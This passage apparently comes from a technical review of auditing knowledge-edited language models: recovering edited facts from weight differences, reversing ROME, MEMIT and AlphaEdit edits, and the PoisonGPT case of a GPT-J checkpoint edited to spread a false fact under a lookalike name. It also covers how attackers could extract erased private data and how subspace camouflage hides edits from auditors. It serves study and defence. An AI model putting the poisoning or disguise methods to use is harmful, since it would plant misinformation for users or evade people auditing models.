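Entropy can also miss a change however well the edit worked. If the base model gives Paris a probability of 98% and the edited model gives Rome 98%, the two entropies are equal and the score is zero, although the answer has changed. This problem most affects facts that the base model predicts with high confidence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would detect the change because it compares the probabilities token by token. It is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. In this example it is 0.63, and in the previous one, where the edited model is less confident, it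 is 0.30. Sun and colleagues use this divergence to look for subjects, but not to rank prompts. It would probably not help separate the edited relation from neighbouring ones, since the answers to their prompts change too.

### From the prompt to the two objects

Sun and colleagues tested the whole process, from the weight difference to the base model's answer to the recovered prompt. Top-20 recall of the original object was 0.74 to 0.81 on CounterFact and 0.42 to 0.65 on zsRE.

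On CounterFact, mistakes about the subject and the prompt can't explain all of the loss, since recall would be about 0.9 if they were the only errors. The rest is probably because the base model doesn't always give the answer that the dataset lists as true. If so, the test is stricter than necessary for an auditor who wants to know what the model answered before the edit. The auditor only needs to ask the base model the right question, whether or not its answer is correct.

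To get the new object, the auditor would put the same question to the edited model. Sun and colleagues measured the last step of this process, though not the process from end to end. When they gave the edited Llama-3 the true prompt, its most likely output matched the new object exactly for all the ROME edits, though there were again only five per dataset. For batches of 100 edits, the match rates were 0.95 on CounterFact and 0.91 on zsRE with MEMIT, and 0.94 and 0.90 with AlphaEdit.

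Multiplying the three Llama-3 figures for MEMIT on CounterFact (0.99 for the subject, 0.94 for a prompt in the top 20 and 0.95 for the answer) gives 0.88, a rough estimate of how often the new object would be among the answers to the top 20 prompts. The auditor would still have to pick it out from those answers.

Whether an edited model gives the new object can depend on the wording of the prompt. When Sun and colleagues reworded the prompt, the MEMIT-edited Llama-3 gave the new object in 52% of CounterFact cases and 80% of zsRE cases. For ROME, the figures were 80% and 100%. An auditor who has found the right relation but not the exact wording used for the edit should therefore try several phrasings before concluding that nothing has changed.

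Spillover makes the relation harder to identify, but it may make the new object easier to find. If the edited model answers "Rome" to the prompts about location, headquarters and builder, while the base model's answers vary, "Rome" stands out as the new object even though the auditor can't tell which prompt the editor used. An easy way to find the new object would be to count how often each new answer appears across the top 20 prompts. Counting doesn't work for the original object, because there is no reason to expect the base model to give the same answer for different relations. To find the original object, the auditor needs the right relation, or at least one with the same answer.

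### What this means for edits that erase private data

Anyone with a copy of the base checkpoint could in principle have asked it for a phone number that was later erased, but the edit lets an attacker find out whom to ask about. Without it, trying ten million names in each of 1,000 prompts would take ten billion queries, and the attacker would have no way to distinguish a sensitive answer from an invented one. After the subject search recovers the person's name, 1,000 prompts in each model are enough, and the edit is a sign that somebody wanted the answer hidden.

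Comparing models from before and after a deletion can also reveal data removed by other methods. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warned in 2019 that retraining a model without a user's data could expose that data to anyone who had both versions. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested this on models from which the data had been removed completely. An attacker who compared the models from before and after extracted significantly more of the deleted text than one who had only the earlier model. The later model contained none of that text, so it must have helped by showing what was missing.

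Withholding the base checkpoint would stop the comparison, but it may not protect the erased answer. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) recovered original answers from edited models alone by splitting the same prompt into unusual tokens. Edits by MEMIT, AlphaEdit and several related methods often failed to cover these versions of the prompt, and the model gave the old answer. This fits how such edits work, because a name made of different tokens produces a different key, so it receives less of the edit. The attacker has to know which prompt to try, and an attacker with both checkpoints can get that from KSTER.

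None of the KSTER experiments used private data, and the base model reliably outputs many of the facts in CounterFact and zsRE. A phone number that appeared a few times in the training data may be harder to extract, even with the right question. But a developer is most likely to edit out a number that the model readily outputs, and the attacker can read such a number from the base model's answer.

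### Finding the subject from outputs alone

The second stage doesn't use the weights, and the first stage may not need them either. Sun and colleagues tested an alternative first stage that uses only the two models' next-token probabilities. It puts each candidate subject into the same fixed sentence that the weight-based search uses, computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions, and returns the names with the largest divergence. The sentence is usually unrelated to the edited relation, but the edit acts at the end of the name, so it usually still has some effect on the prediction.

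Comparing the two models' outputs found the subject in 29 of 30 single ROME edits, missing only one of the five zsRE edits of Qwen2.5. The weight-based search found all 30, but 30 edits are too few to show whether one method is better.

With 100 edits, the gap is wide. The table gives the recall from outputs alone:

| Model | CounterFact, MEMIT | CounterFact, AlphaEdit | zsRE, MEMIT | zsRE, AlphaEdit |
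|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The weight-based search scored at least 0.94 in all of these settings. A batch edit shifts the output for an unedited name slightly in each of up to 100 directions, and for some names these shifts add up to a larger change than a real edit produces. The weight-based search avoids this problem because it uses the direction of the key and ignores how much the model's answer changed.

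For one ROME edit and a list of a few thousand names, the weights add little information about the subject beyond what the outputs provide. They become important when the publisher has made many edits. They should also help with very long lists, where the weight-based search performed well and takes less compute. The output-based method needs a full pass through both models for every name, and Sun and colleagues tested it only on the short list. But it doesn't require the covariance matrix or a correct guess at the editing method, and it works for an auditor who can query the two models but can't download them.

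Subspace camouflage interferes with both methods. On Llama-3 with 100 MEMIT edits of CounterFact facts, recall from outputs fell from 0.66 without camouflage to 0.42 at a moderate strength and 0.03 at a higher one. This is partly because mixing the decoys' keys into the update also changes the model's answers about the decoys. At the higher strength, the model's accuracy on facts about the decoys dropped from 0.51 to 0.36.

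Single ROME edits are harder to hide. At the strongest camouflage setting Sun and colleagues tried, the weight-based search still ranked the true subject about 17th on average among 2,000 CounterFact names, and about 30th on zsRE. An auditor who suspects camouflage could take the top 50 names from the weights and run the prompt ranking on each, for a total of 50,000 prompts per model. The decoys' answers will have shifted too, but the editor optimised the new answer only for the true subject, so the true subject's prompt should show the sharpest fall in entropy.

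## Studies of the edited weights without the base model

An auditor who has only the edited checkpoint sees the sum of the base matrix and the weight difference, `W′ = W + ΔW`, and can't separate the two by subtraction. A ROME edit leaves all the other matrices unchanged, including those that produce the keys, so the auditor can still compute C and the key of any candidate subject.

In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover parts of the edit from W′. They later expanded the paper into *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, where they call the method for finding the new object EditScope. Others have since tried to undo edits without the base checkpoint. Undoing an edit could reveal the original object.

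### Reading the new object with EditScope

EditScope trains the model to decode its own edited matrix:

1. The researchers edit 600 facts one at a time and keep the edited matrix from each edit.
2. They add five new tokens with random embeddings to the vocabulary. These meaningless tokens are the model's entire input, every time.
3. They put one of the edited matrices into the model and train a single layer so that the model outputs the new object of that edit. The edited matrix itself stays fixed. They do the same with all the other matrices.
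4. To read an unknown edit, they insert its matrix and see which object the model outputs.

Since the input never changes, only the inserted matrix can make the output differ from one edit to the next.

On edits by ROME and its corrected version, EditScope gave the right object for 99.4% of edits on GPT-2 XL, 97.6% on GPT-J, 96.5% on Llama-3 and 91.2% on Qwen2.5. The training edits came from 20 relations. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on 11 other relations was two percentage points lower on GPT-J and three points lower on Llama-3. The results for other editors vary much more:

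| Editor | Model | Relations used in training | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99% | 99% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 100% | 100% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 91% | 83% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66% | 61% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

A ROME edit also moves other keys' outputs along r*, which may be why one fixed input can bring out hundreds of different edits. In the worked example, a key of (1, 1, 0) would receive 75% of an edit to A and 53% of an edit to B. Training may therefore give the five tokens a key that overlaps with most subjects' keys. Whichever edit is in the matrix then adds part of its residual, and the later layers turn that into the object, much as they would for the real subject.

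This would explain why the choice of layer matters. Accuracy was high when Youssef and colleagues trained the edited layer or an earlier one, which can change the key, and fell when they trained later layers, which can't. They give a similar explanation, that ROME makes the new object so likely that the model tends to output it whenever the edited matrix is present.

The researchers attribute EditScope's failure on AlphaEdit to the object being less strongly present. But the object is present, because AlphaEdit's edits work when the prompt names the subject. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 97% on GPT-2 XL and 92% on Llama-3. EditScope probably lacks a key that triggers the edit. The parts of different subjects' keys that survive AlphaEdit's projection may have too little in common for one input to match them all. The subject search,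 which found at least 93% of AlphaEdit's subjects with both checkpoints, avoids this problem by testing each name's key separately. The EditScope test was also fairly limited, because for these editors the researchers trained only the layer just before the edited ones.

### What the training edits require

EditScope works without the original weights only in its last step, although the later version of the paper presents it as not needing them. Each training matrix is the base matrix W plus one known edit, so making the training set requires W. The first version is explicit about this, and in its problem statement the decoder has access to the original model, including the matrix that the edit changes. For MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which change five or six matrices at once, the researchers made the edits during training to avoid storing them all, so they needed the base model throughout.

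An auditor who had only W′ would have to add the practice edits to W′ itself. Every training matrix would then also contain the unknown edit, and training would reward the model for outputting the practice object and ignoring the unknown one, which is the one the auditor wants to recover. It might help to remove the unknown edit approximately, by one of the methods described below, before adding the practice edits. Neither approach appears to have been tried.

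EditScope therefore needs the base model only for training, not for each suspect checkpoint. That could suit a platform that hosts many edited copies of one public model. However, anyone who can train EditScope also has W and can subtract it from the edited weights. EditScope's main advantage over the subject search is that it doesn't need a list of candidate subjects.

It is also unclear whether EditScope can output an object that never occurred in training. The tests on unseen relations don't settle this, because different relations in CounterFact often share objects. Of the 31 relations that Youssef and colleagues used, five have languages as objects, three have countries and at least eight have cities. In their examples, Tamil is the new object both for the original language of a film and for an official language of Canada's Northwest Territories. Most objects in these tests had therefore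 probably occurred in training.

The method should work on new objects if the later layers decode the residual as they would for an ordinary prompt, but its accuracy on them could be far lower if the trained layer has learned to choose among the objects it saw in training. Youssef and colleagues don't report a test in which the training and test edits share no objects. Such a test would be easy to run, and it matters because someone planting misinformation could choose an object that isn't in CounterFact.

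### Predicting the relation

Youssef and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify the relation from the edited matrix. They first reduced each matrix to 50 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. They then trained the classifier on 50 edits per relation and tested it on 50 others.

| Relations to choose from | Random baseline | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3 |
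|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 85% | 83% | 57% |
| 30 | 4% | 65% | 57% | 27% |

The edited matrix clearly contains information about the relation. But with 30 relations to choose from, the classifier picked the wrong one nearly three quarters of the time on Llama-3. KSTER did better by comparing the two checkpoints' outputs, ranking the exact prompt first out of 1,000 for about half of Llama-3's MEMIT edits on CounterFact.

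Standard PCA begins by subtracting the average of the training matrices. Since every training matrix contains W, this removes W and leaves each weight difference minus the average weight difference. The classifier therefore works on differences even though its input is the edited matrix, so the base matrix isn't what makes its task hard. Like EditScope, the classifier depends on practice edits made from the same base matrix.

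The classifier may be detecting the types of subject and object rather than the relation itself. The row factor depends on the subject, so a classifier could distinguish edits about people from edits about airports without any information about the relation. The object's type provides further information. Youssef and colleagues repeated the test on facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base, using more varied relations, such as the river that another river flows into, an airport's code and a musician's band. With 15 relations, accuracy was 92% on GPT-2 XL, 84% on GPT-J and 74% on Llama-3, compared with 76%, 73% and 44% on CounterFact. These results are consistent with a classifier that relies on types, because CounterFact's relations overlap more in both subject and object type. A stricter test would use only relations with the same types, such as a person's place of birth and place of death.

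### How much of the edit the top singular component shows

Without the base checkpoint, the auditor also has to work out which matrix the editor changed. This is easy in the two GPT models. More than 80% of the entries of r* have the same sign, so more than 80% of the rows of ΔW point the same way, and adding ΔW makes the rows of the matrix more alike. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine between pairs of rows rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation. In Llama-3, about half the rows of ΔW point each way, so this increase does not appear. An auditor with both checkpoints can find the changed matrix in any model by subtraction.

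The next step is to separate the edit from the rest of the matrix. Singular value decomposition can do this if the edit is large compared with the base matrix. In the worked example, the edit has a singular value of 1.77. Suppose the base matrix has only one component, perpendicular to the edit in both factors. The top component of W′ is exactly the edit if the base component has a singular value of 1, but the edit comes second if that value is 3. When the directions overlap and the singular values are similar, each component of W′ is a mixture of the edit and the base matrix.

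Youssef and colleagues decomposed the edited matrices and compared the rows of each component with the rows of the true weight difference. The table gives the average cosine:

| Component of the edited matrix | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

On GPT-2 XL, the top component is nearly the same as the edit. On GPT-J, most of the edit is in the first two components, and on Llama-3 it is spread over many. The components' row directions are perpendicular, so their squared cosines with the edit's row factor can be added. The averages and standard deviations that Youssef and colleagues report imply that the top four components on Llama-3 account for about 62% of the row factor's squared length, and the top 15 for about 78%.

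Subtracting the base matrix removes the problem because W cancels, however large its components are. Only ΔW remains, so the corresponding cosine is 1 on every model, including Llama-3, where it was 0.20 without the subtraction.

These cosines compare only the rows, so they concern the subject and not r*. On GPT-2 XL, they suggest that an auditor could run the subject search without the base checkpoint, using the top component of W′ in place of ΔW. Even at a cosine of 0.98, the remaining error could matter, because multiplying by C magnifies it in directions where ordinary keys are large. In the worked example, an error of this size could reduce A's lead over B from 0.20 to 0.02. An experiment is needed to show whether real names are far enough apart for the search to work.

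### Deleting the edit to recover the original answer

A high cosine shows that a component resembles the edit, but not that the model's new answer depends on that component. Youssef and colleagues tested for this dependence by deleting the top components of W′ and prompting the model again. They counted how often its next token matched the base model's, using 310 edits per model. The Qwen2.5 figures are for the corrected version of ROME.

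| Model | Top component deleted | Top two deleted | Best result, up to 15 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 88% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 73% | 80% |
| Llama-3 | 5% | 28% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 | 30% | 50% | 63% |

The results follow the cosines closely. Deleting one component undoes most edits on GPT-2 XL, and deleting two does so on GPT-J. On Llama-3, the original answers return gradually as more components are deleted. This is good evidence that the leading components contain the edit and that the original answer often remains in the rest of the model. But each deletion also removes part of the base matrix, which probably explains some of the failures. On Qwen2.5, the model still gave the new object for 24% of edits after 15 components were deleted.

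An auditor who already knows the subject and relation could use this method to find the original object without the base checkpoint. But they wouldn't know how many components to delete, since the researchers found the best number by comparing the results with the base model's answers. The success rates also include any matching next token, even if it isn't part of an object. For example, GPT-2 XL originally continued "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "DVD in the US on", so restoring that answer doesn't reveal a television network.

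AlphaEdit is again much harder. On Llama-3, the best result was 64%, after deleting 2,162 of the matrix's 4,096 components. An auditor who has the base checkpoint can restore W directly. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) concludes that changes to the weights are difficult to revert without the original model. That seems too pessimistic for ROME on GPT-2 XL, but about right for AlphaEdit on Llama-3.

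Deleting whole components undoes every edit in the matrix, including any the auditor wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reversed only chosen edits. They attached an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to every entry of the singular vectors in the leading components of W′. They trained these numbers so that the model's answers about the chosen facts matched those of a copy with the leading components deleted. A penalty discouraged changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject.

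They made 100 ROME edits of CounterFact facts in each model and reversed 50 of them:

| Model | Reversed edits: same answer as the base model | Other edits: same answer as before the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 90% |
| Llama-3 | 76% | 84% |

The test used reworded prompts, and 21% to 31% of the answers already matched the base model before the reversal. The improvement is still large, which suggests that different edits depend on partly different entries of the singular vectors. Separating them was harder after MEMIT edits of Llama-3, where the two figures were 59% and 55%.

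With both checkpoints, the auditor wouldn't need to train anything. After a series of ROME edits, `ΔW C` equals `R̃Kᵀ`, where the columns of K are the edited keys and the columns of R̃ are the residuals, each multiplied by a scalar. If the auditor has identified all the subjects and their keys are linearly independent, then `R̃ = ΔW C K (KᵀK)⁻¹`. The auditor can then compute each edit's rank-one matrix and subtract only the unwanted ones. The main source of error would be the difference between the auditor's keys and the editor's.

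Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already identified the edited facts. *Benchmarking Safety Risks* found that a small classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits from a model's outputs and hidden states. But such detectors need a list of suspected facts to check, and *Position* (2025) points out that they also need training data and perform poorly in some settings.

### One mask for many edits

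Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that all edits depend on. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits of facts from ten CounterFact relations and trained a single mask that sets the same positions to zero in every edited matrix. They trained it to make the model prefer the original object to the new one while changing as few weights as possible. They then applied the mask to 1,700 other ROME edits with the same relations. They also trained masks for MEMIT, using batches of 1,000 edits.

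| Model | Weights removed, ROME | Original object preferred, unseen ROME edits | Original object preferred, unseen MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 68% | 70% |

Without the mask, the original object was more probable than the new one after less than 2% of ROME edits. The mask also worked on ten relations absent from its training data, for 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2. This test is lenient, because the original object only has to be more probable than the new one. With the mask, the model's top prediction matched the base model's for 66% to 77% of the unseen ROME edits.

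Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits share a mechanism in which the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers give it too much weight, and this suppresses the original fact without erasing it. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Xie and colleagues found traces of the original answer in later attention heads, which supports the idea that the old fact survives.

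Although one mask can undo most edits, the row factor of the weight difference varies enough between facts for the subject search by Sun and colleagues to work. The mask sets whole entries of `W + ΔW` to zero, including the part from the base matrix, and it mostly removes entries that the edit barely changed. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the change was 1.85 at the masked positions and 18.47 over the whole matrix, in the units that Holmov and colleagues use. Only 18% of the removed weights were among those that ROME had changed most. The mask therefore seems to work largely by altering the base matrix so that the edit has less effect, and much less by removing a part that all weight differences share.

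The column factors of different edits are still likely to share something. The mask removes far more weights from some output dimensions than from others, up to 75% in one of GPT-2 XL's 1,600. Each output dimension corresponds to one entry of r*, so the residuals of different edits may have a common part that attracts attention to the subject whatever the new object is. Holmov and colleagues don't measure how large this part is. An auditor could estimate it by making a few hundred practice edits, scaling their residuals to the same length, and averaging them. Subtracting the common part from r* might make the new object easier to read by vocabulary projection.

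The mask also depends on the base model, because training it took thousands of edits made from the base matrix, as well as the original objects and the base model's outputs. With both the base and edited checkpoints, a simpler method works without training. When Holmov and colleagues set to zero the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most, the model preferred the original object in more than 90% of cases.

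The mask probably does not succeed by making the original objects in its training facts more likely in general. The 3,000 facts have only 236 different original objects, so this was possible, but it should also have improved an unedited model's answers. When Baser and colleagues trained masks on several later editors and applied them to unedited models, the share of correct answers fell from 22% to between 4% and 14% on GPT-2 XL, fell slightly on GPT-J, and changed little on Llama-3. The mask can therefore damage facts that nobody has edited.

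MEMENTO leaves the weights unchanged and puts 16 trained vectors in front of the prompt. It restored the base model's top answer for 80% of facts not used to train the vectors, averaged over three models and five editors. The editors included MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. A version that uses ordinary text tokens restored 49%, and an auditor could use it on a model that accepts only text.

MEMENTO's added vectors come before the subject, so they can change its key and make it match the edited key less closely, which would weaken the edit. Consistent with this, the total length of `ΔW k` over the edited layers fell by 82% on GPT-2 XL, 87% on GPT-J and 64% on Llama-3 in MEMIT-edited models. But it fell by similar amounts for the facts that MEMENTO failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't enough to bring back the original answer. Training the vectors required the base model's outputs.

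## Published checkpoints: what changes outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers made the edits themselves and knew which model they had started from. Someone auditing a published checkpoint must first identify the base model, and the publisher may have rounded, retrained or merged the weights after the edit. The best-known published model edited with ROME is PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2023.

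### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that the company downloaded GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI and gave ROME's code a single request. The request had the subject "first man who landed on the moon", the prompt "The {} was", and the new object "Yuri Gagarin". The company uploaded the edited model under the name EleuterAI, without the "h", so that users could mistake it for the original.

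The company wanted to warn people that they can't tell where a public model comes from, a problem it was building a product to solve. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page told users it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done, and the company then offered the model under its own name.

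Huynh and Hardouin argue that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. On ToxiGen, the edited model's accuracy differed from GPT-J's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful text, which has little to do with an edit about the moon landing. But a benchmark of general knowledge would probably miss the edit too, unless it included a question about the moon landing.

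An auditor with the original GPT-J would have far more information. Subtracting the two checkpoints should reveal a change in only one matrix, which has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. The original model also supplies the keys and the covariance matrix. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the subject search succeeded on all ten ROME edits of GPT-J.

The candidate list would have been the difficulty, because the edited subject is a description and even a long list of names would not contain it. "Neil Armstrong" would probably not match either, since ROME took the key at "moon". The auditor would have had to notice that no name scored well and then try descriptive phrases. The exact wording may not have mattered much, because the edited model also answered "Yuri Gagarin" to differently worded questions about the first person on the moon. Vocabulary projection might also have helped, since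 finding "Yuri" near the top of the projected tokens would have suggested which phrases to try.

Nobody appears to have published a recovery of this edit, or of any other edit, from a distributed checkpoint. Youssef and colleagues come closest, but they traced edits they had made themselves. PoisonGPT would be an easy test to score because the answer is public, but that also means the test couldn't be blind.

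### Finding the right base

PoisonGPT's name made its base obvious, but other uploads may give no such clue. There are many possible bases. Baser and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 395,000 open-weight text-generation checkpoints in August 2026.

Suppose somebody edits Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the auditor subtracts Llama-3-8B, the version without instruction training. The difference contains the edit plus everything that instruction training changed, so nearly every matrix is nonzero. Subtracting the right base leaves zero in every matrix except the edited one, which makes that base easy to recognise. The auditor can rule out most of the wrong candidates by comparing only a small part of the model that ROME never changes, such as the normalisation weights of a few layers. If the publisher has trained the model further, no candidate matches exactly, and the auditor has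 to look for the closest one.

The two checkpoints also need the same layout. Some software stores matrices transposed or joins several into one. Some research tools rescale weights as they load them, in ways that leave the model's output unchanged but make the weight difference wrong. If the unedited matrices don't subtract to zero, the auditor should check for layout or scaling differences before rejecting the base checkpoint.

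### Rounding to 16 bits

Publishers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers, which can represent only certain values. The step between neighbouring values grows with the weight's magnitude. For a magnitude between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the step is 2ᵉ⁻¹⁰ in float16 and 2ᵉ⁻⁷ in bfloat16, which is less precise but covers a wider range.

*QUAIL* (2026), a paper on making models forget information, explains that when a weight changes by less than half a rounding step, the old and new values often round to the same number. If the base model already uses the same 16-bit format as the edited model, any change that small is lost, because the old weight is already a representable value.

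For a change of 0.00005 to one weight, the table gives the steps and the change that remains after rounding. All values are in millionths, so the original change is 50.

| Base weight | float16 step | Change left in float16 | bfloat16 step | Change left in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.001 | 0.95 | 50 | 7.6 | 53 |
| about 0.02 | 15 | 46 | 122 | 0 |
| about 0.08 | 61 | 61 | 488 | 0 |

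In bfloat16, this change vanishes from every weight larger than about 0.016. In float16, it vanishes only from weights larger than 0.125.

After rounding, the weight difference is a rank-one matrix plus a small error in each entry. Its exact rank is usually the maximum possible, which is 4,096 in GPT-J, even though only one fact has changed. The edit is still visible in the singular values, because its entries follow a single pattern, unlike most of the rounding error.

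Suppose the edit to GPT-J has a singular value of 1. Its typical entry is then 1/√(4,096 × 16,384), or 122 millionths. If the weights are around 0.02, the typical rounding error is the spacing between adjacent float16 values divided by √12, or 4.4 millionths. The largest singular value of a matrix of unrelated errors is roughly the typical error times (√4,096 + √16,384), or 0.0008. The first singular value of the weight difference would therefore be more than a thousand times the second.

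The same estimate for bfloat16 gives 0.007, but it is less reliable. A typical entry of the edit is only one rounding step in size, so many entries round to zero and the rounding errors depend on the edit. The remaining entries keep their signs, so the first component should still point in roughly the right direction.

A singular value of 1 is probably a cautious assumption. A matrix of this size with random weights of around 0.02 would have a largest singular value of about 3.8. Youssef and colleagues found that the top component of an edited GPT-J matrix mostly resembled the edit, which suggests that the edit is at least about as large as the largest components of the base matrix.

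Rounding still requires some changes to the procedure:

- The auditor should convert the base to the published model's format before subtracting, so that the unedited matrices cancel exactly.
- To find the number of edits, the auditor should count the singular values above the gap instead of using the rank. In a batch, the weakest edits may fall below it.
- The auditor should discard the components below the gap before multiplying by C, which would magnify some of the errors.

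### Quantisation to fewer bits

Quantisation rounds weights much more coarsely, often to 8 or 4 bits, to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that 8-bit steps are often fine enough to preserve the small weight changes that unlearning methods make. Four-bit steps hide most of these changes, so the model again gives answers it was supposed to have forgotten.

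Factual edits seem to survive quantisation better. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) applied MEMIT to Llama-3-8B in ten separate batches of 50 zsRE edits, then quantised the edited models with two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ. It scored how closely the output matched the new object, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.89 without quantisation.

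| Bits per weight | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The edits mostly survived at 4 bits. The zeros at 2 bits are weak evidence about editing, because the models had also dropped to roughly chance on a general knowledge test.

The contrast with unlearning may come from how the changes are distributed. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that weight changes concentrated in a few layers survive quantisation better than changes spread thinly across the whole model. MEMIT changed five layers here, and ROME changes only one matrix, so a ROME edit should be at least as durable. This is an inference, because Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't test ROME.

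Quantisation greatly changes the weight difference, even if the edit still works. Suppose a simple 4-bit scheme spreads 16 values evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The step between values is about 0.0125, a hundred times the typical entry in the GPT-J weight difference. If the auditor quantises the base model in the same way and subtracts, about 99% of the entries are zero. The other 1% differ by a full step because those weights were close enough to a rounding boundary for the edit to push them across it.

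These jumps follow the direction of the edit, so over thousands of entries they add up to approximately the right change. This may be why the edited fact can survive when so few weights differ. The difference is far from rank one, but its first singular value could still be clearly larger than the rest. In this example, the largest singular value of the noise would be roughly a quarter of the edit's.

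The gap would be narrower if the auditor couldn't reproduce the publisher's quantisation, which is a real possibility because GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to decide how to round. Subtracting the unquantised base would then leave a rounding error in every entry. The largest singular value of that error would be about 0.7, compared with 1 for the edit. Nobody appears to have tested the subject search on quantised models.

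### Fine-tuning after the edit

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and training method, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND as editors but not ROME. The table shows how often 100 MEMIT edits of zsRE facts worked before and after training on commonsense questions. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a low-rank addition to some of the matrices.

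| Model | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-2 XL | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 76% | 23% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but by very different amounts. GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, was the most stable of the three.

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested ROME by making 50 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and training each edited model on web text, CounterFact statements, film reviews or instructions. They removed training text that shared keywords with the edited facts, so the training didn't directly contradict the edits. Even so, the models forgot edited facts more readily than facts they had learned in their original training. ROME edits survived best after training on CounterFact statements, which have the same format as the edits.

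The original answer seldom came back. In one example, Wen and Zhang changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

| Stage | Three most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After 0.4 passes through the web text | Apple 30%, Intel 18%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After two passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

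An auditor who compared only the first and last models would see that Intel had replaced Microsoft and might report Intel as the new object. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with another edit. The edit changed the object from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

Full fine-tuning after an edit adds a second matrix F to the weight difference, which becomes ΔW + F and generally has full rank. The edit can still persist in the model's behaviour. On GPT-J, edits worked almost as well after fine-tuning as before.

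F is harder to separate from the edit than rounding error is. The rank-one matrices that make up a training gradient are similar for similar tokens, so fine-tuning can produce large singular values of its own, and the edit may not be the largest component. The auditor should multiply each of several leading components by C and test the results against the candidate subjects. A component that closely matches a candidate is more likely to come from an edit than one that matches none.

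LoRA is easier to handle. If the adapter doesn't touch the edited matrix, the difference there stays rank one. If it adds a rank-16 update to that matrix, the difference has rank at most 17, and its row space normally still includes the edited direction. The auditor can then score names by ρ, as for a batch of edits. KSTER's high recall on batches of 50 and 100 suggests this could work, although adapter directions may interfere with the search differently from the keys of other edited subjects.

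An edit can also stop affecting the model's output while remaining intact in the weights. Cheng and colleagues made 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned only the layers that the editor had not changed. The edits' success rate fell from 96% to 72%. Because the edited matrices stayed the same, subtracting the base weights would give the same difference as before fine-tuning, so the subject search should find the failed edits as easily as the working ones.

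Further training can also leave both the edited behaviour and the weight difference intact. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, edits in layer 1 lasted about as well as the model's original knowledge.

An auditor who can isolate the edit's component can add it to the base matrix to approximately rebuild the model as it was just after the edit, before the later training. The auditor can then compare the rebuilt model with the base, using the prompt ranking from KSTER's second stage. Neither model would have the many unrelated output changes that fine-tuning causes. In the Windows Mobile example, the rebuilt model should answer "Apple" again.

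### Merging and deliberate disguise

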